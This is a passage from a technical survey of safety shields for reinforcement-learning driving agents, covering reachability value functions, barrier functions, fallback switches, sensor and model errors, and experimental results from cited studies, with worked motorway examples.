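The shield prevented all the collisions, and the agent reached its goal slightly more often. In one scenario, the unshielded agent changed lanes too early and hit a lorry, while the shielded agent changed lanes a little later and reached its goal. But the agent already avoided collisions in 99.5% of the scenarios without the shield, so the test shows how the shield corrects a fairly competent driver rather than a beginner, which would have needed more corrections.

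They also tested the method on a physical model racing car about half a metre long. The shield used the car's laser scanner to detect obstacles and allowed for modelling and measurement errors, which the researchers had estimated from recorded drives. The trained agent drove into an obstacle without the shield, but with the shield the car went around the obstacle and reached the goal.

The guarantee in the traffic experiment covers only the planning horizon of 0.8 seconds. Suppose the leading vehicle in the motorway scene were 20 m away instead of 50 m and braked fully. After 0.8 seconds, its rear would be at 33.44 m, and the front of the ego vehicle, accelerating at 4 m/s², would still be behind it at 25.28 m. A shield that checks only those 0.8 seconds would accept the acceleration, although the ego vehicle is already too close to stop behind a braking car. Zero collisions in 2,000 scenarios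 do not rule out such a case, because recorded drivers rarely brake as hard as they can.

Kochdumper and colleagues suggest either having a fail-safe planner take over when the shield finds no safe action, or requiring every plan to end in a safe standstill, as Shao and colleagues' method does. The fail-safe planner can help only if it has a safe plan ready before the car enters a state like the one 20 m behind the leading vehicle.

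## Shields from safety value functions and simulated fallback manoeuvres

The set-based shield approves a plan only if the ego vehicle could carry it out to the end without reacting to anything. But the shield repeats this check several times a second, so the vehicle can react. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability takes these reactions into account by treating driving as a game. At every step, the ego vehicle chooses the action that best preserves its safety margin, and the other road users respond with the action that reduces it most, within the limits of the model. Solving the game gives each state a *safety value* $V$, which is the smallest margin that will ever occur from that state onwards if both sides act this way.

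### The recursion behind the safety value

Let $g(s)$ be the safety margin in state $s$, such as the gap to the car ahead, with negative values for collisions. Let $f(s,u,d)$ be the next state if the ego vehicle takes action $u$ and its surroundings respond with $d$. Then

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{g(s),\ \max_{u}\min_{d}V\big(f(s,u,d)\big)\Big\}.$$

The worst margin from now on is the smaller of the present margin and the worst margin after the next step. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* that the order of max and min lets the response of the surroundings depend on the action already chosen, which makes the result more cautious.

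Because $V$ appears on both sides, an algorithm starts with $V=g$ and applies the formula until the values stop changing. In the small car-following game from the section on rule-based shields, a gap of zero cells is a crash, so $g$ is the gap minus one. With a gap of 3 and a closing speed of 2, the value starts at 2. The first pass lowers it to 0 and the second to −1, so the state is identified as dangerous on the second pass, as in the earlier search. The value also gives the safety margin. At a closing speed of 2, $V$ is the gap minus 4, so a gap of 5 leaves one cell to spare.

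The states with $V\ge0$ form the largest set that any shield could protect. From each of them, the ego vehicle's best action leads to a state with at least the same value, whatever the surroundings do. None of these states is a collision, because $V$ is never larger than $g$. If $V$ is negative, the surroundings can respond to any choice of actions in a way that eventually causes a collision, so no shield can guarantee safety.

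In the motorway scene, the worst case is that the leading vehicle brakes fully, and the ego vehicle's best response is to brake fully too. The leading vehicle stops after 2.5 seconds, by which time the gap has shrunk from 50 m to 25 m. The ego vehicle is still moving at 10 m/s and needs another 6.25 m to stop. The smallest gap is therefore $V=18.75$ m, the same value as the barrier function $h$.

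$V$ and $h$ are equal whenever the ego vehicle is at least as fast as the leading vehicle. If the ego vehicle is slower, $V$ is the current gap and $h$ is larger. Except where the cars have already collided, both functions are non-negative in exactly the same states, so the two shields protect the same set but differ in when they intervene.

### The least restrictive switch

The usual shield based on $V$ leaves the agent's actions unchanged until $V$ reaches zero, then switches to the action that maximizes the worst-case value. Control engineers call this shield *least restrictive* because it would lose its safety guarantee if it intervened any later.

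Suppose the leading vehicle in the motorway scene starts braking fully while the agent asks to hold 30 m/s. The value falls by 30 m per second, so it reaches zero after 0.625 seconds, and the switch then brakes fully. Both cars stop with their bumpers just touching. (A shield that decides every 0.1 seconds must act at 0.6 seconds, because holding speed for one more step would make $V$ negative.)

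A barrier shield with $\gamma=3$ intervenes earlier, ruling out full acceleration of 4 m/s² after 0.125 seconds and requiring some braking after 0.29 seconds. By 0.625 seconds, the car is braking at about 5 m/s², whereas the switch goes from no braking to 8 m/s² at once.

The difference matters more in ordinary traffic, where the leading vehicle continues at 20 m/s. After the 1.9 seconds calculated earlier, the switch brakes fully, which raises $V$ by 20 m per second. It returns control to the agent as soon as there is room again. If the agent still holds its speed, $V$ falls by about 10 m per second until the switch takes over again. With a decision every 0.1 seconds, the car would at first brake fully in about one step out of three. This rapid alternation is called *chattering*. Steady braking at 2.7 m/s² would have kept $V$ constant. The barrier shield with $\gamma=3$ would brake at no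 more than about 2.2 m/s² and keep a margin of nearly 7 m.

A switch can avoid chattering by keeping the fallback in control for a minimum time. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) used this approach for a mobile robot with a learned path-tracking controller. The shielded robot stayed within the required 0.9 m of its path, but the fallback had to remain in control for 12.45 seconds each time, and the robot's average speed fell.

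### Swapping lanes with a human driver

A switch also ignores what the agent was trying to do. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2020) replaced the switch with a constraint. When $V$ drops below a small threshold, the car may take any action that keeps $V$ from falling further, whatever the other driver does. An optimizer picks whichever of these actions best follows the planned course.

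In the motorway scene, this would be no gentler than the switch, because only full braking keeps $V$ from falling if the leading vehicle might brake fully. The constraint helps when the car can also steer, because several combinations of steering and braking may then be safe.

Leung and colleagues tested it on two cars that start side by side and have to swap lanes within a limited distance, as traffic does when joining and leaving a motorway. The shielded planner used predictions of human behaviour and replanned about three times a second; it was not a reinforcement-learning agent. A lower-level controller applied the constraint 100 times a second by looking up $V$ in a precomputed table. The table covered seven variables: the relative position and heading of the two cars, their speeds, and the ego vehicle's sideways speed and turning rate.

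The ego vehicle was a full-size experimental car, and the other was a virtual car that a person steered with a joystick. Both drove at about 8 m/s on average, and the person sometimes swerved carelessly into the ego vehicle's path. The switch kept $V$ highest, but it braked heavily and swerved sharply, in one run far out of its lane. The constraint was almost as safe as the switch and, measured by the forces on the car, almost as comfortable as a controller with no shield.

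Neither method kept $V$ above zero, although in theory both should have. In one run, $V$ fell from about 0.5 m to −0.3 m within a few tenths of a second. The car did not crash, but a driver trying to hit it could have forced an overlap of 30 cm. Leung and colleagues attribute the drop below zero mainly to their model, which assumed the car could steer to any angle instantly, but its steering took about two seconds to move from one extreme to the other.

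A higher threshold would not have solved the problem, because two cars side by side started with a value of only about 0.5 m, and any threshold above that would have prevented the lane swap altogether. The model also overstated how abruptly the other car could change direction, so the ego vehicle sometimes swerved away from a car that was merely driving slightly off-centre in its own lane.

A second value function, for a roadside wall, worked poorly. Because it intervened only at the last moment, the car braked almost to a standstill and then steered as far as it could. Ordinary limits on the planned path brought the car back smoothly. Leung and colleagues therefore recommend value functions for road users whose behaviour is uncertain and path limits for fixed obstacles.

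The table's safety guarantee holds indefinitely only if the other car is no more capable than the ego vehicle. If the other car could always catch up, no starting distance would be safe forever, so the guarantee would cover only a limited period.

### Learning the value function from a camera

Tables of $V$ are practical only for a handful of variables, so researchers also train neural networks to estimate it. Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, trained a safety critic that judges an action from the car's camera image and speed. During training, it also needs the distance $g$ to the edge of the road. After each step from state $s$ to state $s'$, the critic's estimate $Q_S(s,u)$ moves towards

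$$(1-\gamma)\,g(s)+\gamma\min\{g(s),\,Q_S(s',u')\},$$

where $u'$ is the action a separate safety policy would take next. Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor, which rises from 0.85 to 1 during training. At 1, the formula becomes the recursion for $V$ without an opponent, because the car is alone on the track. Below 1, the present margin always counts for something, which makes repeated updates converge. If the estimate for the agent's action falls below 3 m, roughly the length of the car, the safety policy takes over.

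They tested this on a simulated version of England's 3.8 km Thruxton circuit. For comparison, they computed a fixed value function from a simple car model and gave it the car's exact position. The table shows how much of a lap each agent completed on average over five training runs.

| Shield | Takes over below | Share of lap completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62% |
| Fixed value function | 3.0 m | 26% |
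| Fixed value function | 4.2 m | 49% |
| Learned value function | 3.0 m | 80% |

The results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points even for the learned value function. The fixed function with the larger threshold had helped at the start of training, when its agent completed almost 80% of a lap and the unshielded one little more than 5%. But it triggered braking so often that the car drove at less than 10 km/h. As the agent learned to go faster, the fallback began to cause failures. It braked as hard as possible while steering towards the middle of the track, and at racing speed this made the car lose grip and spin. The simple model did not include tyre grip, so this manoeuvre was optimal only in the model. The learned safety policy was trained in the full simulator and recovered more smoothly.

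Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a neural approximation loses the hard safety guarantee. Even small errors matter because the switch acts at the last moment. If a network overestimated $V$ by 2 m in the motorway scene, the switch would start braking 0.07 seconds late, and the ego vehicle would hit the fully braking leading vehicle at 5.7 m/s. A higher threshold prevents this only if the designer knows how large the error can be.

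### Barrier functions from adversarial training

A value function can also replace a hand-built barrier function, which removes the difficulty of finding a valid $h$. Oh and colleagues prove that $V$ is itself a valid barrier function for discrete steps and protects the largest possible safe set. One form of their condition is

$$\min_d V\big(f(s,u,d)\big)\ \ge\ (1-\lambda)\,V(s),\qquad 0\le\lambda<1 .$$

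The best safety action never lowers $V$, so at least one action always satisfies the condition. With $\lambda=0$, the condition allows no decrease in $V$, as in Leung and colleagues' constraint. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the condition approaches the switch's test, but the shield still selects the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

To apply this to systems too complex for a table, Oh and colleagues train one network to control the robot, an opposing network to choose disturbances, and a critic to estimate the resulting safety value. At run time, the shield needs the worst disturbance for any action it checks, including actions the trained controller would never take. They therefore train another disturbance network against many controllers saved at different stages of training, and use its output instead of searching over all possible disturbances.

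Oh and colleagues ran their main test on a simulated four-legged robot described by 36 variables, with an adversary that could push its body with up to 50 newtons. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 16% without a shield, 38% with a least restrictive switch and 100% with the learned barrier. The switch also chattered so much that the robot made little progress. They attribute the switch's low success rate to network errors, which do more damage when the shield intervenes at the last moment.

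Fifty successes in 50 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. The adversary was also a trained network, so a stronger one might exist. For trained networks, Oh and colleagues prove robustness only against disturbance policies close to the learned one. They suggest further checks, such as statistical calibration after training or fast simulations while the robot is running. They did not test the method on a car.

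### Why the simulation must include the fallback

A shield can also simulate the agent's action followed by a fallback manoeuvre that ends in a known safe state, instead of using $V$. This is the same principle as the fail-safe trajectory in the previous section. Engineers often call this arrangement a *Simplex architecture*, in which an untrusted controller drives, a simpler trusted one provides the fallback, and a switch chooses between them.

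Some designs simulate only the untrusted controller and switch to the fallback when the simulation predicts a collision. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that this does not guarantee safety, because the fallback may take over too late to stop the vehicle. For the same reason, the set-based shield requires every plan to end in an invariably safe state.

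The switch must therefore act before the car leaves the *recoverable set*, the states from which the fallback can keep it safe. This set depends on the chosen fallback and can be much smaller than the set with $V\ge0$. If the fallback in the motorway scene braked at only 6 m/s², the car would have no distance to spare, and the shield would have to intervene immediately.

Miller and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the switch itself. They reshaped the reward so that the best switching policy is provably safe if its total reward is non-negative. In most of their simulated scenarios, which included aircraft avoiding obstacles, the learned switch used the untrusted controller significantly more than existing methods did.

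### Three ways to use a fallback

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare three methods that use a fallback differently.

- **Model predictive shielding** simulates the agent's controller for one step and the fallback after that. If the simulation is safe, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.
- **Backup barrier functions** simulate the fallback from the present state and use the smallest margin along the way as a barrier function. The shield then projects the proposed action onto the permitted ones. Xu and colleagues and Squires and colleagues built their barriers on the same idea.
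- **Gatekeeper** looks for the longest time the agent's controller could continue before the fallback has to start. If it finds any such time, the agent stays in control.

In the motorway scene with steps of 0.4 seconds, model predictive shielding lets the agent hold its speed at first, as the set-based shield did. Gatekeeper would calculate that the agent could continue for up to 0.625 seconds. Its longer search brings no benefit here because delay only makes braking more urgent. The search helps when the fallback is blocked now but will be available later.

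Kim and colleagues simulated such a case on a five-lane road. The ego vehicle's lane was clear, another vehicle was moving in the next lane, and the fallback was to change to an empty lane beyond that one. Model predictive shielding and the backup barrier made the ego vehicle change lanes unnecessarily, because they tested whether the lane change was possible now or one step later. Gatekeeper checked up to six seconds ahead and let the ego vehicle drive straight on, because it could still change lanes later.

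In a second test, a robot had to pass through a narrow hallway in which an obstacle kept returning. The obstacle filled the hallway's width and moved faster than the robot, whose fallback was to hide in a side pocket. The robot kept retreating to the pocket with the other two methods, but with gatekeeper it waited for the obstacle to pass once and then went on to the goal.

| Method | Proposed action kept, motorway | Proposed action kept, hallway | Reached the goal in the hallway |
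|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 60.8% | 28.8% | no |
| Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | 55.3% | no |
| Gatekeeper | 100% | 87.5% | yes |

Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts, provided gatekeeper's search includes a switch after one step. It also accepts every state in which the backup barrier does not change the agent's action, except possibly some at the edge of that region. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the percentages are averages over only five trials per scenario, and the trials used a conventional controller instead of a learning agent.

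Their equations also contain no unknown disturbance, so a plan that relies on a lane change in six seconds assumes that the traffic is predicted correctly for that long. If another vehicle can accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s², the simplest set-based model allows it to be up to 144 m from its predicted position after six seconds. Under that assumption, gatekeeper would rarely find a safe plan that far ahead on a busy road.

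### Fallback switches on driving agents

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021) used a switch of this kind with a reinforcement-learning driver in *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles*. Their system, Simplex-Drive, changes lanes in dense simulated traffic. Its fallback controller uses *velocity obstacles*, which in their basic form are the velocities that would lead to a collision if the other vehicle kept its current course and speed. They proved the design correct and report that the car always stayed safe without driving worse, even when the learned policy would have left the safe states. If the fallback used only basic velocity obstacles, the proof would not cover the vehicle ahead braking suddenly.

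*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) tested a similar switch on one-tenth-scale racing cars. In simulated races against other cars, the switch eliminated all collisions for a controller that steers towards a point further along the track. The fallback was a cautious version of another racing controller. According to the study, proving safety would require verifying both this fallback and the switch.

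## Assumptions behind the guarantees, and what happens when they fail

Every safety proof for a shield depends on the designer's assumptions about how other drivers, the car itself and its sensors will behave. The table compares these assumptions for the main types of shield.

| Shield | What it protects | How long the guarantee lasts | What others may do | Model it needs | If it finds no safe action |
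|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-distance rules | gaps long enough to stop in | indefinitely | brake up to an agreed limit; drivers behind must react in time | braking limits and response times | brakes |
| Shield computed as a game | the winning region | indefinitely, within the model | any move in the model | finite model of road and traffic | has no rule outside the winning region |
| Wang's barrier shield | states in which every margin is non-negative | one step at a time | brake fully in their own lane | equations in which the action enters linearly | gives up the rear distance, then relaxes γ |
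| Wang and Althoff's set-based shield | plans that end in an invariably safe state | for the plan, then indefinitely by braking | any lawful movement | acceleration limits, lane map, car model | follows the stored plan, then an emergency controller |
| Safety value function | states with $V\ge0$ | indefinitely, if the other car is no more capable | any movement within set limits, even a hostile one | joint model of both cars with few variables | takes the action with the best worst case |
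| Simulated fallback | states from which the fallback works | until the fallback reaches a safe state, then indefinitely | whatever the simulation includes | model of the car under its fallback controller | starts the fallback |

A shield needs the backup in the last column when another driver breaks a rule, when the car responds differently from the model, or when the solver fails to find a safe action that exists. Without these failures, a shield that starts inside its safe set would in theory never need the backup.

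### Longer plans and lawful lane changes

Wang and Althoff tested how the planning horizon affects two of these shields. They varied the horizon from 0.04 to 4 seconds and gave the car random actions, so the shield had to correct it constantly. A run counted as unsafe if the car caused a collision or left the road. The share of unsafe runs rose with the horizon under Wang's barrier shield but was zero at every horizon under the set-based shield.

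The barrier shield assumes that the cars ahead may brake fully, but it doesn't account for lawful lane changes. In an example from the comparison, both shields' predictions are good enough for 0.4 seconds. After one second, a neighbouring car has changed lanes while keeping a safe distance from the ego vehicle. Only the set-based prediction includes this movement.

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s in an empty lane, and a car 35 m ahead in the next lane drives at 20 m/s. Both can brake at 8 m/s². The other car crosses into the ego vehicle's lane after 0.3 seconds, when the gap is 32 m and the safe distance is 31.25 m. A shield that decides every 0.04 seconds can still brake in time. But if the ego vehicle committed at the start to holding its speed for one second, the gap shrinks to 25 m. If the other car then brakes fully, the ego vehicle hits it at 10 m/s, even if it brakes fully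 too.

The experiment is good evidence against using this barrier shield for long plans, but weak evidence against barrier functions in general. It tested one design, which the shield's author had built for single steps of 0.04 seconds and later extended to longer plans for the comparison. Because the shield's constraints depend on the car's state, Wang and Althoff estimated the later states from the vehicle model and applied the same constraints to them. They kept the prediction that had been adequate for one step. The comparison did not include a barrier that predicts further ahead, such as Xu and colleagues', which simulates every vehicle until it has stopped.

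The two papers describe the barrier shield's guarantee differently. In 2022, Wang claimed safety for infinite time, provided that others obey the law. In 2023, Wang and Althoff listed the same shield's guarantee as covering one time step. They give no reason for the change, but the two descriptions probably refer to different things. A single check covers only the next step, and the infinite-time claim extends it by the usual induction from one step to the next.

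That induction works for an ideal shield that acts continuously, but the actual shield acts in steps, which in the motorway scene can put the car about half a centimetre outside the safe set. A small extra margin might cover the error, but the proof doesn't include one, so "one time step" is the more cautious label.

The set-based shield's infinite-time guarantee also relies on induction, but its stored fail-safe trajectory keeps the car safe if a calculation fails. The barrier shield has no stored plan and must find a new action at every step.

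### What "zero unsafe runs" means

Wang and Althoff give a detailed breakdown of the random-action runs with their set-based shield. The percentages correspond to the following numbers of runs.

| How the run ended | Share | Runs out of 2,816 |
|---|---|---|
| No safe course along the road at the start | 16.48% | 464 |
| No matching steering plan at the start | 1.13% | 32 |
| Collision attributed to another vehicle | 11.51% | 324 |
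| Goal reached | 23.79% | 670 |
| Time ran out | 47.09% | 1,326 |

"Zero unsafe" means that the ego vehicle caused no collisions and never left the road. About one in seven of the 2,320 runs that got under way still ended in a collision.

That rate would probably be lower in real traffic. The random actions made the ego vehicle brake for no reason, and a real driver behind it, unlike a recorded one, would usually have braked too. Wang's earlier tests on highD counted any collision with another vehicle, and the trained agents using the barrier shield had none. Their driving was less erratic than the random actions, and that shield also protects the gap to the car behind when it can.

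Blaming the car behind for a collision can excuse the ego vehicle too readily. German traffic regulations require a following driver to keep enough distance to stop, but they also forbid the driver in front from braking hard without a compelling reason. A shield that checks only distances can allow needless hard braking, and a court might then hold the ego vehicle partly responsible.

Wang and Althoff removed the 464 scenarios without a safe course along the road before training their agent, leaving 2,352. The agent never caused a collision in training, but that result does not cover the infeasible starting states they removed. Such states can occur on a real journey, for example when another driver cuts in too closely. The guarantee then no longer applies, although a safe manoeuvre may still exist.

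The test was also short, with 2,320 runs of at most 40 seconds each, or at most about 26 hours in total. If the runs were independent, zero failures would be compatible with a failure rate as high as about 0.13% per run, at 95% confidence. The main evidence for the guarantee is therefore the proof. The test checks whether the program implements the proof correctly and whether recorded drivers stay within the predicted sets. It provides little evidence of how a physical car would respond, because the ego vehicle existed only in the simulator.

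### When the car differs from its model

Engineers can test a model by *conformance checking*, which means recording how a real vehicle moves and checking whether each recorded movement lies inside the set that the model predicts. If one lies outside, they have to enlarge the set. Wang and Althoff say that their simplified vehicle model needs such a check, but they don't report carrying one out. Even a successful check covers only the recorded conditions, so a model that matches a car on dry asphalt may not match it on snow.

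One wrong parameter can make a shield accept an unsafe gap. Wang and Althoff set the maximum acceleration and braking in their experiments to 11.5 m/s², which would require a friction coefficient of about 1.17. With that value for both cars and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the safe distance in the motorway scene is 30.7 m. If the road allows both cars only 8 m/s², the true safe distance is 40.25 m, so the shield would accept a gap almost 10 m too short. This doesn't affect results in a simulator that also uses 11.5 m/s², but engineers would have to change the value before using the shield on a road.

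In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) measured what happens when a shield assumes too much grip. They used a simulator for one-tenth-scale racing cars and an agent trained to turn lidar scans (laser distance measurements) directly into steering and speed. The agent had trained on five tracks with gentle left-hand corners and was tested on three with sharper corners and right turns. The shield's barrier was the clearance the car would keep during the best of three emergency manoeuvres: braking straight ahead, to the left or to the right.

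Three versions of the shield differed in what share of its clearance the car could lose per step. The conservative version allowed 8% and the permissive version 55%. The third moved between these limits according to how familiar the lidar scan was, as measured by a network trained on the agent's own observations. All three assumed a friction coefficient of 1.05, but the true value was 0.6 in half of the tests.

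| Shield | Crashes in 60 laps, friction as assumed | Average lap | Crashes in 60 laps, low friction | Average lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | – |
| Conservative | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Permissive | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Adjusted by familiarity | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

When the friction matched the model, all three versions prevented every crash, as the theory predicts. On the slippery track, only the versions that kept a larger margin in the corners did so. The conservative shield's proof no longer applied there, but its extra clearance happened to be enough. Compared with the permissive shield, the conservative shield was only about one second per lap slower when the friction matched the model, and it was slightly faster on the slippery track.

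The adjusted shield's success may not carry over to other roads, because its network can't detect friction. The network made the shield cautious in sharp corners because they were unfamiliar to it, and those corners were also where low friction was most dangerous. On a familiar stretch of road with invisible ice, the network would detect nothing unusual and the shield would remain permissive. Borquez and Fisac describe the results as preliminary and call for tests on real robots.

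### Measuring the car's behaviour while it drives

A designer can guard against model error by assuming weaker brakes, but this makes the shield conservative even when the brakes work well. As calculated earlier, a shield that assumes the ego vehicle can brake at only 6 m/s² requires the full 50 m gap in the motorway scene.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, avoid choosing one fixed value. They prove safety once for a whole family of models, and the shield narrows down the family from measurements during operation. In one of their examples, a train's actual acceleration $a$ depends on the commanded acceleration $u$ through

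$$a=\theta u+\varphi ,$$

where the shield doesn't know $\theta$ and $\varphi$ but has bounds on them. If $B$ is the strongest braking command, the train can count on a deceleration of at least

$$\underline\theta B-\overline\varphi ,$$

where $\underline\theta$ is the lower bound on $\theta$ and $\overline\varphi$ is the upper bound on $\varphi$.

Suppose the ego vehicle in the motorway scene has a maximum braking command of 8 m/s². The shield's initial bounds are at least 0.75 for $\theta$ and at most 0.4 m/s² for $\varphi$. These guarantee a deceleration of 5.6 m/s², so the safe distance is 55.4 m if the leading vehicle can brake at 8 m/s². After some measurements, the bounds improve to 0.95 and 0.2 m/s², which raises the guaranteed deceleration to 7.4 m/s² and reduces the safe distance to 35.8 m. The proof requires the car to start in a state that is safe under the original bounds, which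 here means a gap of at least 55.4 m.

Measurements contain noise, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. Suppose the noise in a measurement of $\varphi$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and the shield allows a one-in-ten-million chance of error. A single measurement then needs a safety allowance of 2.6 m/s², while the average of 100 independent measurements needs only 0.26 m/s². The shield subtracts the allowed chance of error from a total *safety budget*. When the budget runs out, the shield stops updating its bounds but keeps enforcing the existing ones. The theorem guarantees that the probability of ever leaving the safe states is at most the original budget.

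The agent can learn when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must decide without seeing their values. Otherwise, it could keep only the measurements that suggest strong brakes. For the same reason, the shield must not reuse a measurement in a later cycle.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on simulated trains, a robot crossing a river and an aircraft avoiding another. No shielded agent crashed during training or testing. For trains on varied slopes with low sensor noise, the agent with the adaptive shield earned an average reward of 9.1, compared with 5.8 for an agent whose shield never updated its bounds. An unshielded agent earned 10.0 but crashed about 100 times during training.

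In the aircraft test, the other aircraft either follows the collision-avoidance rules or may do anything, and the agent infers which from its observations. A driving shield could similarly relax its worst-case assumptions about a driver who appears to obey the rules. But it could not treat obedience as fixed, because a driver who has behaved well for a minute can still make a mistake in the next second.

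The guarantee also requires the real system to belong to the modelled family. Feng and colleagues allow an unknown quantity, such as the slope of a track, to vary with position as long as it changes no faster than a known rate. Slope usually meets this condition, but grip may not, because a road can change from dry to icy within a metre.

### Learning probabilities without trusting them too much

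Shields that accept some risk need the probabilities of other vehicles' actions. In the small car-following game, the car ahead dropped back with probability 0.1, and holding speed at a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 2 carried a crash risk of 2.8%. Suppose an engineer estimates that probability from 50 observed steps, and the car ahead drops back in two of them. The estimate is 0.04, which gives a crash risk of 0.5%, so a shield with a 2% threshold would wrongly allow the car to hold its speed. If the true probability is 0.1, the chance of the car ahead dropping back two or fewer times in 50 steps is 11%.

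*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate. If an event occurs twice in 50 observations, the 95% confidence interval for its probability extends up to 0.137. At that value the crash risk is 5.1%, so a shield that assumes the worst value in the range blocks the action. With more observations, the range narrows and the shield allows more actions.

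Their shield also limits the total risk of a journey, which a separate threshold for each action can't do. It gives the agent a risk budget, and before each action, the agent must assign a budget to each situation that might follow. The average of these budgets, under the worst probabilities in the range, may not exceed the current budget.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this shield can allow every policy that is safe for all probabilities in the range. This is consistent with Heck and colleagues' proof that a shield limiting total risk must sometimes interfere with a safe agent, because the shield in their example had no information about how the agent would have behaved in the other situation. Here, the agent commits in advance, so if it puts the whole risk budget into one situation, it has none left for the other.

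The tests used small benchmark tasks, including a version of Pac-Man, but no driving tasks. Shields based on single estimates often missed the required safety level when they had few or moderately many samples. The robust shields met it, but could not be built from too few samples. Observation alone can't show that an event is impossible, so the method requires advance knowledge of which events can occur, or of the smallest probability that any possible event can have. Both are hard to establish for a motorway, where a lorry may lose its load.

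### When the sensors are wrong

A shield can protect the car only from objects that appear in its input data. If the agent and the shield use the same sensor data and a vehicle is missing from it, the agent may drive towards that vehicle and the shield will allow this, because its calculation contains no obstacle. Detecting the vehicle late can also lead to a collision. At 30 m/s, with a maximum deceleration of 8 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 56.25 m to stop, so if the sensors first report a stationary car at 40 m, it hits the car at about 16 m/s even with immediate full braking.

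Smaller errors can also use up the safety margin. If the sensors measure the leading vehicle's speed in the motorway scene as 22 m/s when it is actually 20 m/s, the shield calculates a safe distance of 26 m, which is 5.25 m too short. Wang and Althoff allow for errors of 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s in the ego vehicle's own position and speed. A larger allowance would cover larger errors in measuring known vehicles, but not a vehicle that the sensors have missed.

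A shield can also brake for an object that doesn't exist. If an attacker feeds the sensors false signals of a stationary car just ahead, the shield brakes fully. A driver following 10 m behind at the same speed, who takes a second to react, hits the ego vehicle at 8 m/s. Under legal safety, the tailgater is to blame, so this wouldn't count as a failure of the shield. The shield might make such an attack more effective, because it must brake for any object it accepts as real, whereas an agent without a shield might ignore the false car.

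Giving the shield separate sensors would help if they failed for different reasons from the driver's. Low sun may blind two cameras at once, while a camera and a radar are less likely to miss the same car. But the designer must decide what the shield does when the sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever either sensor reports an object, an attacker can make the car brake by fooling only one of them.

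The problem becomes harder when the shield is a network that estimates safety from images. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents a method that adjusts such a shield according to its recent errors. The network estimates the safety value of the agent's action. After the next image arrives, the method calculates a new value and records how much the first estimate overstated safety. It then uses the errors so far to set a margin, subtracts that margin from later estimates, and switches to a learned safety policy if the result is too low.

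The allowance depends on an error level $\alpha_t$, which changes after every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the error rate that the designer accepts, $\lambda$ sets how fast $\alpha_t$ changes, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the allowance was too small and 0 otherwise. A lower $\alpha_t$ makes the allowance larger. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$, each error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and each correct step raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five is an error.

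The method guarantees a long-run error rate, which is much weaker than guaranteeing no collisions, because the errors could all occur in the most dangerous moments. Huriot and colleagues also do not prove that the safety policy is safe. The method measures the network's error largely against the network's own next estimate, so if the camera misses another car in both images, the two estimates can agree and the error goes undetected.

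Even so, the adjustment helped in simulation. In one task, a car had to reach goals among fixed and movable obstacles, using only camera images. The table shows averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps. A violation is any step in which the estimated safety value was negative, whether or not the car hit something.

| Control method | Violations per run | Goals reached per run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 287.2 | 5.92 |
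| Switch with a fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| Adjusted switch, accepted error rate 20% | 36.0 | 1.20 |
| Adjusted switch, accepted error rate 10% | 19.9 | 0.80 |

The adjusted switch had up to seven times fewer violations than the fixed one, but both made the agent far less useful. In a simpler task, Huriot and colleagues added random disturbances, which were absent from the network's training, to the car's speed and steering. The adjusted switch again had fewer violations than the fixed one but did not prevent them all.

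Borquez and Fisac's racing shield relies on the same lidar sensor as its agent. Their familiarity measure might detect a damaged sensor if its scans look strange. It would be less useful against a false obstacle that looks like an ordinary wall or car. They changed the friction in their experiment but left the scans accurate, so they did not test either case.

### From simulator to road

Of the experiments described so far, only Leung and colleagues' lane-swapping test used a full-size car. The test showed that the car steered more slowly than the vehicle model had assumed. However, the other car was virtual, and no reinforcement-learning agent was driving. Kochdumper and colleagues tested a shielded learning agent on a physical car, but one only half a metre long.

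Wang and Althoff chose a vehicle model that had already been used in real test drives, but they tested their shielded agent only in simulation. A road test would also include the delays and detection errors of the car's sensors. A simulator that uses the shield's own vehicle model and gives it perfect positions can't reveal errors in the model or in position measurements.

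## Computing time and preparation costs

The amount of computation in each control cycle determines whether a shield can keep up with real traffic. Before the car drives, a computer may have to prepare tables, reachable sets or networks, and engineers have to design the shield and prove it correct. Designers can often reduce one kind of work by doing more of another. For example, a safety value function needs a huge amount of preparation but very little computation while the car is driving, whereas a set-based shield does most of its computation then.

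### What a slow calculation costs in metres

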